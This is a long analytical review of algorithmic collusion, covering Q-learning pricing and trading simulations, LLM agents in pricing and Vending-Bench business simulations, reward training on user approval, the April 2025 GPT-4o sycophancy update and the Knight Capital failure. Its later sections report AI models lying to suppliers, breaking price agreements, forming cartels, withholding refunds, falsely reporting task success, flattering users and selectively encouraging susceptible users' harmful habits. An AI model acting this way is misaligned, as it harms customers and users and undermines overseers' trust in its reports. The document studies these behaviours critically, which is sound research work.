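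Other researchers point to too little exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries in an electricity market. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration and not to any great sophistication. In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov analysed two memoryless learners with a choice between cooperating and competing. If exploration fades too fast, an algorithm that happens to believe cooperation pays better will never gather the evidence against it. If exploration continues at a constant rate for ever, the algorithms do not settle on cooperation. (Banchio and Mantegazza's algorithms keep cycling without settling, so the results need not conflict.)

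Abada and colleagues also simulated firms that chose quantities and could remember the previous period. They set the final exploration rate at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the algorithms cooperated less when they explored more. One would expect this if cooperation were a mistake, but it is not conclusive evidence. Heavy exploration could also make a punishment strategy harder to learn, because one algorithm's experiments create noise for the other, as Calvano and colleagues had noted in 2020.

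### Tests that separate the two

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues replied to the argument that learning errors explain high prices, using a market like the one Asker and colleagues had studied. The unit cost was 1, the monopoly price was 2, and there were again 15 possible prices. They combined several tests in which genuine and spurious collusion should produce different results.

| Test | If collusion is genuine | If collusion is spurious |
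|---|---|---|
| Remove the algorithms' memory | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Make the algorithms care only about the present | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Force one algorithm to cut its price | The rival punishes it | No punishment follows |
| Explore at random from neutral starting estimates | Prices can stay high | Prices fall |

With high starting estimates and no random exploration, memoryless algorithms settled on prices well above cost. With neutral starting estimates and random exploration, they almost always reached about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same was true of algorithms that had a memory but gave almost no weight to future profits. Under random exploration, prices rose only as the algorithms gave more weight to future profits, eventually bringing in more than 80% of monopoly profit. A forced price cut then led to punishment, but it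 did not when high starting estimates had kept prices up among algorithms that had no memory or gave little weight to future profits.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion seems to come from one way of exploring, and that patient algorithms with a memory can collude genuinely. But the printed rate at which exploration fades is twenty times the fastest they had considered adequate in 2020 for algorithms with a memory. If the rate is not a misprint and also applied to those algorithms, then they had little chance to try most prices in most situations.

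Asker and colleagues found experimentation much less effective. They combined it with high starting estimates and stopped it after twice the time the original algorithm took to settle, whereas Calvano and colleagues used random exploration alone. When Calvano and colleagues combined the two methods, prices moved closer to cost as random exploration gained weight. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much exploration a real firm would pay for, since every experiment means charging a price that the algorithm estimates to be less profitable.

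Genuine and spurious collusion can also contribute to the same price. Asker and colleagues tested patient firms that remembered past prices and found that prices stayed above the competitive level even when the algorithms updated every estimate. They showed that the threat of punishment through lower future profits was one cause, but a comparison with algorithms that could not respond to past prices suggested that a significant part of the increase did not depend on punishment.

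Removing an algorithm's memory gives only indirect evidence about the original algorithm, because it shows what a different algorithm would have learned. It also matters which memory the researchers remove. Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* found that algorithms with no information about their rivals' past prices can still sustain high profits by learning to punish themselves for leaving the collusive price.

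A forced price cut can also mislead researchers who look only at whether prices fall. According to the 2023 reply, Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms from the 2020 experiment punish price increases as well as cuts. Calvano and colleagues call this puzzling but consistent with genuine collusion, since some textbook strategies respond to any deviation. The profit calculation matters more here than the shape of the price path.

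In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), the most successful algorithms learned a strategy that is easier to interpret. They keep their price after a good result and change it after a bad one. If one of two such sellers cuts its price, it does well and keeps the low price, while the other does badly and cuts its price too. Both then do badly, so both return to the high price. This punishment would be too short to deter a price cut in the two-price market above, where the seller gains $20 from the cut and loses only $5 in the period of punishment. Whether the strategy deters undercutting therefore depends on the market's payoffs.

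### Lock-in, timing and the length of training

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning firms can lock in a high price from a neutral start, with every price's estimated value at zero. If all the firms happen to charge the high price throughout the period of experimentation, its estimated value becomes positive while the others stay at zero, so no firm ever tries to undercut. The paper gives a positive lower bound on the probability of this.

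Their proof applies equally to the competitive price, so chance can lock in either price. They also give conditions under which the learned estimates produce a strategy that punishes undercutting for ever, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Without punishment, charging the high price is generally not an equilibrium. The same learning method can therefore produce spurious or genuine collusion, depending on the run.

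In nearly all of these experiments, the firms change their prices at the same time or take turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Asynchronous Price Updating*, let each firm change its price at random times and varied how often the two firms changed prices together. (Asker and colleagues use "asynchronous" differently, for a learner that updates only its estimate for the price it charged.) For memoryless algorithms, collusion disappeared when the firms rarely changed prices together, as expected if spontaneous coupling depends on simultaneous price changes.

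Results for algorithms with a memory were more mixed. Collusion was very robust to differences in timing if each algorithm could observe its rival's current price. If it could observe only the rival's average price since its own last price change, collusion required the firms to change prices together most of the time. Punishment apparently depends on clear information about the rival's behaviour, whereas spurious collusion among memoryless algorithms depends on the firms changing prices together.

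Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that even genuine collusion between algorithms threatens real markets. They found that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Competitors must also commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues think that so much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

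The 2020 experiment with mid-range settings took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018, and at that pace 850,000 periods would take about 16 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices begin to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation, but Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to a different market.

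Slow learning can also reduce total reward enough to outweigh a better final policy. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained agents on a simple game of cooperation and compared their total rewards over a million rounds. An agent that explored briefly and never fully settled earned about 17% more than one that slowly reached the best outcome. A firm judged on total profit might therefore sensibly choose the algorithm with the worse final policy.

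Grondin and colleagues confirmed that it is hard for all agents to earn high profits when their settings differ. More complex agents that also learned to model the other agents' behaviour largely overcame this problem, so the need for identical settings may be a limitation of simple Q-learning and not of algorithmic collusion in general. In any case, Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing.

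### Traders that hold back

The same two explanations appear in securities trading. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several speculators who know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. The speculators trade alongside *noise traders*, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who respond to the price but not to information about value. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

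A hypothetical example shows why the speculators might want to hold back. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $24 more than its current price. Each share they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Speculators' purchases | Price rise | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 each (competition) | $16 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 each (holding back) | $12 | $72 | $72 |
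| 9 and 6 (one breaks ranks) | $15 | $81 | $54 |

Both speculators do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. When they hold back, the price moves only half of the way from the old price to the true value, compared with two-thirds of the way when they compete. The price is then less *informative*, meaning that an outsider can learn less from it about the asset's value.

Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms did hold back and earned more than competing traders would. Prices became less informative and strayed further from the asset's value. Liquidity, or how much people can trade without moving the price much, also fell. The usual reasoning in models of this kind is that if informed traders buy less on a given piece of news, each share they buy signals a larger gap between the price and the asset's value. The market maker then raises the price more for each share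 bought, so everyone else pays more to trade.

### "Artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity"

The speculators have two ways to reach this outcome. When noise trading is light and many of the investors ignore information about value, the algorithms learn a *price-trigger strategy*. Each speculator trades cautiously, which should keep the price near a certain level for a given asset value. In the next period, the speculators see that price and what the asset was worth. If one of them bought too much, the price will have moved too far, and the others respond by trading aggressively. This reduces everyone's profit, so the threat of it discourages speculators from deviating. Dou and colleagues call this collusion driven by "artificial intelligence".

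In the example, a speculator that breaks from the collusion by overtrading pushes the price up by $15 instead of $12. The others can detect this if noise traders never move the price by more than $1, but not if noise traders often move it by $12. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders could not sustain a price-trigger strategy when noise is high. Such traders also could not sustain one when the price closely follows the asset's value, because their own trades would then reveal too much of what they know.

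The algorithms still earned high profits under those conditions because of a learning error called *over-pruning bias* in the abstract. For example, suppose noise traders move the price up or down by $12 with equal probability while the second speculator buys 6 shares. If the first speculator buys 9 shares, it earns either $189 or −$27, an average of $81. If it buys 6, it earns either $144 or nothing, an average of $72, so buying 9 is better on average but riskier.

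Now suppose the algorithm starts with both averages right and moves an estimate halfway towards each new result. One bad result from buying 9 shares cuts that estimate from 81 to 27. Buying 6 now has a much higher estimate, so the algorithm switches, and the estimate for buying 9 stays at 27. One bad result from buying 6 lowers its estimate only to 36, so it would take two in a row for the algorithm to switch back to buying 9.

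Good luck does not correct the bias. If buying 9 shares has an unusually good result, the algorithm keeps doing it, and later results bring the estimate back down towards the average. A run of bad luck can then still make the algorithm abandon that trade. The algorithm therefore tends to discard aggressive trades and keep cautious ones, as a risk-averse trader would. When every speculator does this, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

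Changes in the market affect the two mechanisms differently.

| | Price-trigger strategies | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More patient algorithms | More collusion | Little effect |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore information about value | Noise traders |
| Settings that raise profits | More exploration together with slower learning | Giving more weight to recent results |

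The patience test works here as it does in the pricing experiments, because the algorithms' patience matters only if future punishment affects what they do. Over-pruning is spurious collusion by the standard of Calvano and colleagues, but Dou and colleagues call both mechanisms collusion because both raise profits above the competitive level.

In some markets, the amount of noise is not enough to tell whether collusion or a learning error raised prices. In *Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers whose algorithms ignored competitors' prices. These sellers reached competitive prices when their price experiments gave noisy results, and supra-competitive prices when the results were clear. A learning error raised prices there too, but at low noise levels.

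### Is it collusion if nobody agreed?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objected to Dou and colleagues' study of trading algorithms. Brown counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the study's 44 pages. Brown argues that "collusion" means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet Dou and colleagues themselves say that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

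Brown is right about the everyday meaning of "collusion", and in many countries competition law also requires an agreement. Economists use the word differently. Calvano and colleagues follow Harrington, who defines collusion as requiring a scheme of reward and punishment that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. Price-trigger strategies meet this definition without any agreement. Brown's complaint has more force against the over-pruning half of the results, because over-pruning does not meet the definition and "collusion" there describes only the profits.

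The claim that this is simply how markets work is harder to dismiss, because informed traders ordinarily limit their orders to avoid moving the price, without colluding. But Dou and colleagues' competitive benchmark already includes traders who account for their own price impact. In the example above, competing speculators buy 8 shares each, so this ordinary restraint doesn't explain the further reduction to 6. That reduction makes the market less liquid and prices less informative, whether or not one calls it collusion.

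These simulations cannot show that the algorithms behave worse than the human traders they would replace, who may also learn to avoid provoking one another. If humans do so to the same extent, Brown's headline would describe markets fairly but would not justify them.

### What better algorithms would change

If high prices come from learning errors, they should fade as algorithms improve. But if they come from strategies that are best responses to each other, better learning won't necessarily remove them, and might even help the algorithms find those strategies.

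Good evidence supports the first prediction. In experiments by Asker and colleagues, firms that cared only about current profit priced competitively once their algorithms could evaluate prices they had not charged. Abada and colleagues tested a more advanced algorithm, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. It did not end up cooperating, and it consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed. Den Boer and colleagues also report that the first alternative pricing rule outperforms Q-learning.

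The second prediction also has support. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, profit gains tended to be largest when the algorithms explored extensively and learned gradually, and under these settings the algorithms also played best responses more often. With three sellers, more exploration and slower learning raised the gain from 64% to about 75%. Calvano and colleagues also cite work by Frick, who used algorithms of the same general type as the advanced ones that Abada and colleagues tested. Frick's algorithms learned genuine collusion, and did so much faster than Q-learning.

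Similar algorithms therefore competed in one study and colluded in another. The markets differed, and presumably so did the details of training. "Better" is also ambiguous. An algorithm can be better at finding mistakes in its own estimates, exploiting a weak opponent, or reaching a profitable arrangement with a strong one, and these abilities may push prices in different directions.

Firms might also decline to improve their algorithms. Dou and colleagues argue that if one speculator adopted a better algorithm, its rivals' strategies would become unprofitable and they would upgrade too, until hardly anyone made a profit. All the speculators would foresee this and keep using simple algorithms. But the experiments gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings, so they did not test whether any would choose not to upgrade.

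Abada and colleagues examined that choice and found that choosing the cooperative Q-learner is not individually rational, because the more sophisticated algorithm beats it. Managers who choose their algorithms freely can end up in a competitive market, though this is not the only possible equilibrium. Abada and colleagues suggest that if firms do stay with overly simple algorithms, that might itself be a sign of tacit collusion. The algorithms would still be making a mistake, but their owners would be choosing not to correct it.

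Replacing tables with neural networks may not eliminate optimisation failures in trading algorithms. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used deep reinforcement learning to train investors and compared them with the optimal policy of someone who fully understood the market. The trained investors behaved broadly like this benchmark but fell quantitatively short of it in some conditions.

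Greater ability can also bring new kinds of harm. Goldstein's slides for the 2026 European Central Bank forum describe later work in which the trading algorithms can plan ahead. The algorithms buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, then sell together, causing a crash-like fall in the price. This makes the market more fragile and prices more volatile.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the paper behind those slides, identifies two obstacles to this kind of coordination. Each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan once a large bubble has formed, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who deviated. The algorithms overcame both obstacles with compound price-trigger rules, which they discovered without communicating.

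The paper also shows that coordinated bubbles can be an equilibrium, so this behaviour need not come from a learning error. It is close to the pump and dump that Mizuta's learner discovered, except that several learners carry it out together. The earlier Q-learners harmed the market by trading too little on what they knew, whereas the planners harm it by trading heavily together to push the price away from the asset's value.

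## Language models rewarded for profit or approval

A Q-learner has to discover price wars by updating a table of estimates, but a language model's training text already describes them. The model can therefore collude, bluff or flatter before it receives any reward. This makes its conduct harder to explain, because it could come from the training text or from the reward.

In many experiments, researchers tell a model to make as much money as it can. This instruction differs from a reward because the experiment doesn't change the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so profitable behaviour isn't reinforced. The model may mislead a supplier because lying is profitable, because businesspeople in its training text do so, or because it has misread the market. Researchers can call this behaviour optimal only if they compare what the model earned with what it could have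 earned by acting differently.

In other experiments, researchers train the model on sales, votes or approval. The reward then shapes the model's behaviour, so researchers can ask directly whether the best policy under that reward is harmful, although the model may fall well short of that policy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now also tune language models directly on trading rewards.

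### Prices that depend on the wording

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 into the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two sellers set prices for 300 periods. Before each decision, the model received up to 100 past periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. It was prompted to maximise long-run profit, without the demand formula or any way to contact its rival. The sellers' prices still rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, whereas Q-learning had taken hundreds of thousands.

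The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the model should not do anything to "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. The first prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked directly, models given either prompt agreed 20 times out of 20 that lower prices sell more, so the extra information in the second prompt doesn't explain the difference.

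Wording also affected profits in auctions. Bidders told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. Ren and colleagues describe another experiment in which a rival changed how market data was presented but not the numbers themselves, and the model's prices still changed.

Sensitivity to wording does not prove that either pair of sellers played badly. An agent that had worked out its best policy would not abandon it because of a hint that told it nothing new, but repeated pricing has many equilibria, and each prompt might lead a pair to a different one.

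Some evidence suggests genuine collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because they fear that rivals will punish a price cut. The models' notes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid, and did so more often under the prompt that led to higher prices. Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulation, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed the run. The model charged substantially more. When a rival cut its price, the models also tended to lower their own prices for several periods.

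However, a model that keeps its price high to avoid a price war may be wrong that one would follow a price cut, or may overestimate the losses. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 times the cost of production, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Under the researchers' demand formula, two sellers who both charge 1.79 earn about 32.5 each per period. If one cut its price to 1.61 and the other stayed at 1.79, the first would earn about 36. Charging 1.79 is therefore the better policy only if a cut would provoke enough retaliation to outweigh that gain. A best-response check like the one Calvano and colleagues ran on their Q-learners would show whether it would.

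The GPT-5.2 sellers earned 27.2 on average, well short of 32.5, so their prices must have varied between sellers, periods or runs in ways that lost some of the gain. GPT-4 sellers sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which would reduce profit even for a perfect cartel. This was probably not due to a general inability to find a good price, because GPT-4 earned at least 99% of the best possible profit in nearly every period after the first 100 when it had the market to itself.

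Prompting the sellers to be impatient had no visible effect on prices. The average price was 1.685 when the prompt described earlier profit as always preferable, and 1.689 without that phrase. High prices that persist when Q-learners are made impatient are a sign of spurious collusion. The evidence is much weaker here, because a prompt does not fix a language model's discount factor the way code fixes a Q-learner's. The new prompt even made the models 1.7 times more likely to discuss price wars in their notes, perhaps because it mentioned the future.

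### Sellers who price themselves out of a sale

High prices can be unprofitable. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each seller could sell one lot of metal per round for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In some sessions, the sellers could message one another.

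The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 sellers. The last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |

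Sellers who could talk to each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices. They seem to have earned less, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. Selling every lot at $90 would have earned them $1,500 in total. The sellers' best policy depends on how stubborn the buyers are, but any trade between $80 and $100 leaves both sides better off than no trade. These sellers colluded, but they also did a poor job of maximising profit, which was their assigned goal.

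The last row needs a different interpretation because the chief executive's message changed the sellers' objective, and their behaviour changed with it. The message said that management tracked the average price of their completed trades and would "decommission" any seller without healthy margins. A seller can do well on that measure by selling a few lots at a high price.

High prices in such markets may not be a sign of collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which human buyers and sellers who knew only their own valuations quickly found the competitive price. The 2026 study used newer language models instead of humans and ran each market ten times.

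The competitive outcome was six trades per round at $2.00. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades, and its markets achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains from trade. Its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time, and the round often ended before they agreed on a price. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, reaching 91% in the last round, but its prices were still about three times as scattered as those of Smith's subjects. Average prices for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 13 and 24 cents above $2.00, respectively.

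Struski and colleagues warn that if language models miss the competitive price even without colluding, a price above it is weak evidence of collusion. One-cent price cuts, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as a possible signal between sellers, are also weak evidence, because they could just be the habit that stalled the other market.

The instructions may partly explain why the agents left profitable trades undone, which looks like a clear optimisation failure. The agents were told to trade at the best possible price and also to maximise profit, but not how many offers the round allowed. Testing them with a longer round or a plainer warning about the cost of not trading would show how much of the failure is due to the models.

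### A year of running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a more open-ended task, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500, and is scored on its final bank balance. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

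Some of the deception raised the balance. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought from no one else and obtained a 40% price cut. It also withheld refunds from customers and later listed this among its successful strategies.

Models in the Arena have often made price agreements and often broken them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 as the only model in its games to propose fixing prices, and reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell water for at least $2.15 a bottle and then charged $2.14. The bottles cost $1.50, so the cut lowered Sol's profit per bottle from 65 to 64 cents, while Claude Opus 5's water sales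 fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

A single profitable trick does not show that dishonesty is the best policy for the year. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 won with a record $11,182, but only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals, including 11 agreements. But that figure is its average balance when it ran the business alone. It had no rivals to make price agreements with, so breaking such agreements could not have contributed to the figure, though lying to suppliers might have.

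Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the three models, tested in September 2026, did not collude but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Running alone, they ended the year with $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537 respectively. By contrast, GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone, according to a summary by Distill Intelligence.

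Comparisons like these do not separate the effect of honesty from that of business skill. A better test would run the same model many times, allowing lies in some runs and preventing them in others, perhaps by having suppliers check every claim, and then compare the balances. If the model earned as much when it could not lie, its lying would be a habit it had before the test.

The model's beliefs about the test also affect the results. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test and recalled the paper describing that test. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was staged, placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. An agent that believes its suppliers are imaginary may be more cautious, or more willing to lie, than it would be in a real business.

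### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In Byrd's social media experiment, a separate learner chose the tone and the language model only wrote the posts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, directly trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, campaign for candidates and post about news. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 audience members simulated by another language model chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

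The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%. The last two columns show how often another language model judged the messages to contain misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
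| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. In the sixth, it fell while engagement still rose. The paper's abstract makes the results look more dramatic, partly because it uses relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen on social media. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The figures it pairs for elections come from different models.

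Deception can explain very little of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. The extra misleading pitches were about 0.3% of the total, so they would have added only 0.3 points even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win. The judge missed some misleading pitches in a check against human labels, but it would have to miss nearly all of them for deception to explain the whole gain. Deception could explain more of the gain from Qwen's posts, where extra disinformation could account for up to about 3 of the 7.5 points.

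The misleading claims could therefore be mostly a by-product. An audience that likes specific, confident descriptions will reward invented details as well as true ones. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The best policy might be just as specific and entirely accurate.

One could train a second model in the same way but remove misleading messages before the audience sees them. If it won as often as the first, the deception would not be part of the best policy. Longer training would also help, because El and Zou went through their data only once, and the deception might grow or fade with more passes.

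When El and Zou changed the reward by defining audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of a biography, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was real, but this test does not show what caused it.

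### How a model learns to single out susceptible users

An earlier experiment links reward to harm more directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested. After a few rounds of training on the ratings, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded, because they rated it badly if it admitted the error.

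The researchers then made most users give sensible ratings, while a small group, as few as 2%, rewarded the model for approving of their harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A small example shows why rarity doesn't protect these users. Suppose a susceptible user gives 1 point for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and other users do the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rewards are:

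- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96;
- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96;
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 1.00.

A model earns the most reward by treating susceptible users differently from others. On average, this earns only slightly more than honesty, but training compares replies within each kind of conversation, and the difference is 2 points in conversations with susceptible users. Because the model's reply depends on what the user has written, it can change its behaviour in those conversations without losing reward in others.

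It needs a clue to who is susceptible. Suppose 90% of susceptible users use a certain phrase, and so do 1% of the others. Then 1.8% of all users are susceptible and use the phrase, and 0.98% use it but are not susceptible. About 65% of the people who use the phrase are susceptible, so encouraging them earns more reward than honest advice. If 5% of the other users used the phrase, only 27% of the people who use it would be susceptible, and honest advice would earn more. With these rewards, encouragement earns more only if the phrase is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others.

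In the experiment, the chatbot had strong clues about which users were susceptible, because the researchers gave those users backgrounds that suggested gullibility and gave the others backgrounds that suggested independence. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility. Real users might be harder to tell apart, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have more evidence to use.

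This is good evidence that the reward favoured harmful behaviour. Such behaviour grew as training went on, and the researchers examined the version with the highest reward, which a developer would probably choose to release. The model also gave different advice to nearly identical users when their traits suggested they would reward different things. But the researchers designed the users' ratings, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them.

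Attempts to fix the problem changed the harmful behaviour but did not always remove it. When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of booking. In the therapy conversations, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that got through. That harm went beyond anything the filtered data rewarded, so it resulted partly from how the model generalises as well as from the objective.

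Weak optimisation may also have limited the harm. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but the training was unstable and harm did not increase much. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months after that paper appeared, a similar problem arose in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users instead of helping them. It praised poor ideas, validated doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

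OpenAI explained the failure in two posts within a week of withdrawing the update. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in the usual automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

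A badly weighted reward can make a harmful policy optimal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 5 + 4w. The honest reply scores higher until w reaches 3/7, or about 43%, and the flattering one scores higher above that. Near that point, a small increase in w can change which reply is best.

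The favourable user trials suggest that the model was doing well on what OpenAI measured, which fits a faulty objective better than failed learning. OpenAI also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Ratings of single replies don't measure how a user feels after weeks of flattery, so part of the fault may lie in the ratings as well as in how much weight OpenAI gave them.

None of this shows that flattery was the best policy under the combined reward. An honest, pleasant model might have scored higher, in which case training produced an easy way to please people instead of a better one. Retraining the model with less weight on user ratings and everything else unchanged would show how much the weighting contributed to the flattery. OpenAI's posts do not report such a test.

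## Records from real markets

Court records, regulators' orders and price data show what firms have done outside the laboratory. The people who compiled them seldom knew what objective a program was maximising, and none could rerun the market with a different objective. None of the cases below is a confirmed example of a deployed program that learned to manipulate by itself. A software fault caused the clearest failure, and people devised the bidding strategy that came closest to a harmful best policy. Learning software probably set prices at some German petrol stations, but outsiders do not know what it learned.

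### A fault that cost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

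Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August the switch activated Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded.

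Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in other stocks. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

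From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but staff did not usually read messages of that type. Almost as soon as the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which no automatic control enforced. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by starting the old function on those servers as well.

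Knight's router did not learn and had no objective to maximise, so this was not strictly an optimisation failure. But like the erratic market maker, the router hurt its own firm as well as the market, so Knight had a strong incentive to stop it.

### Electricity bids that lost money in the market

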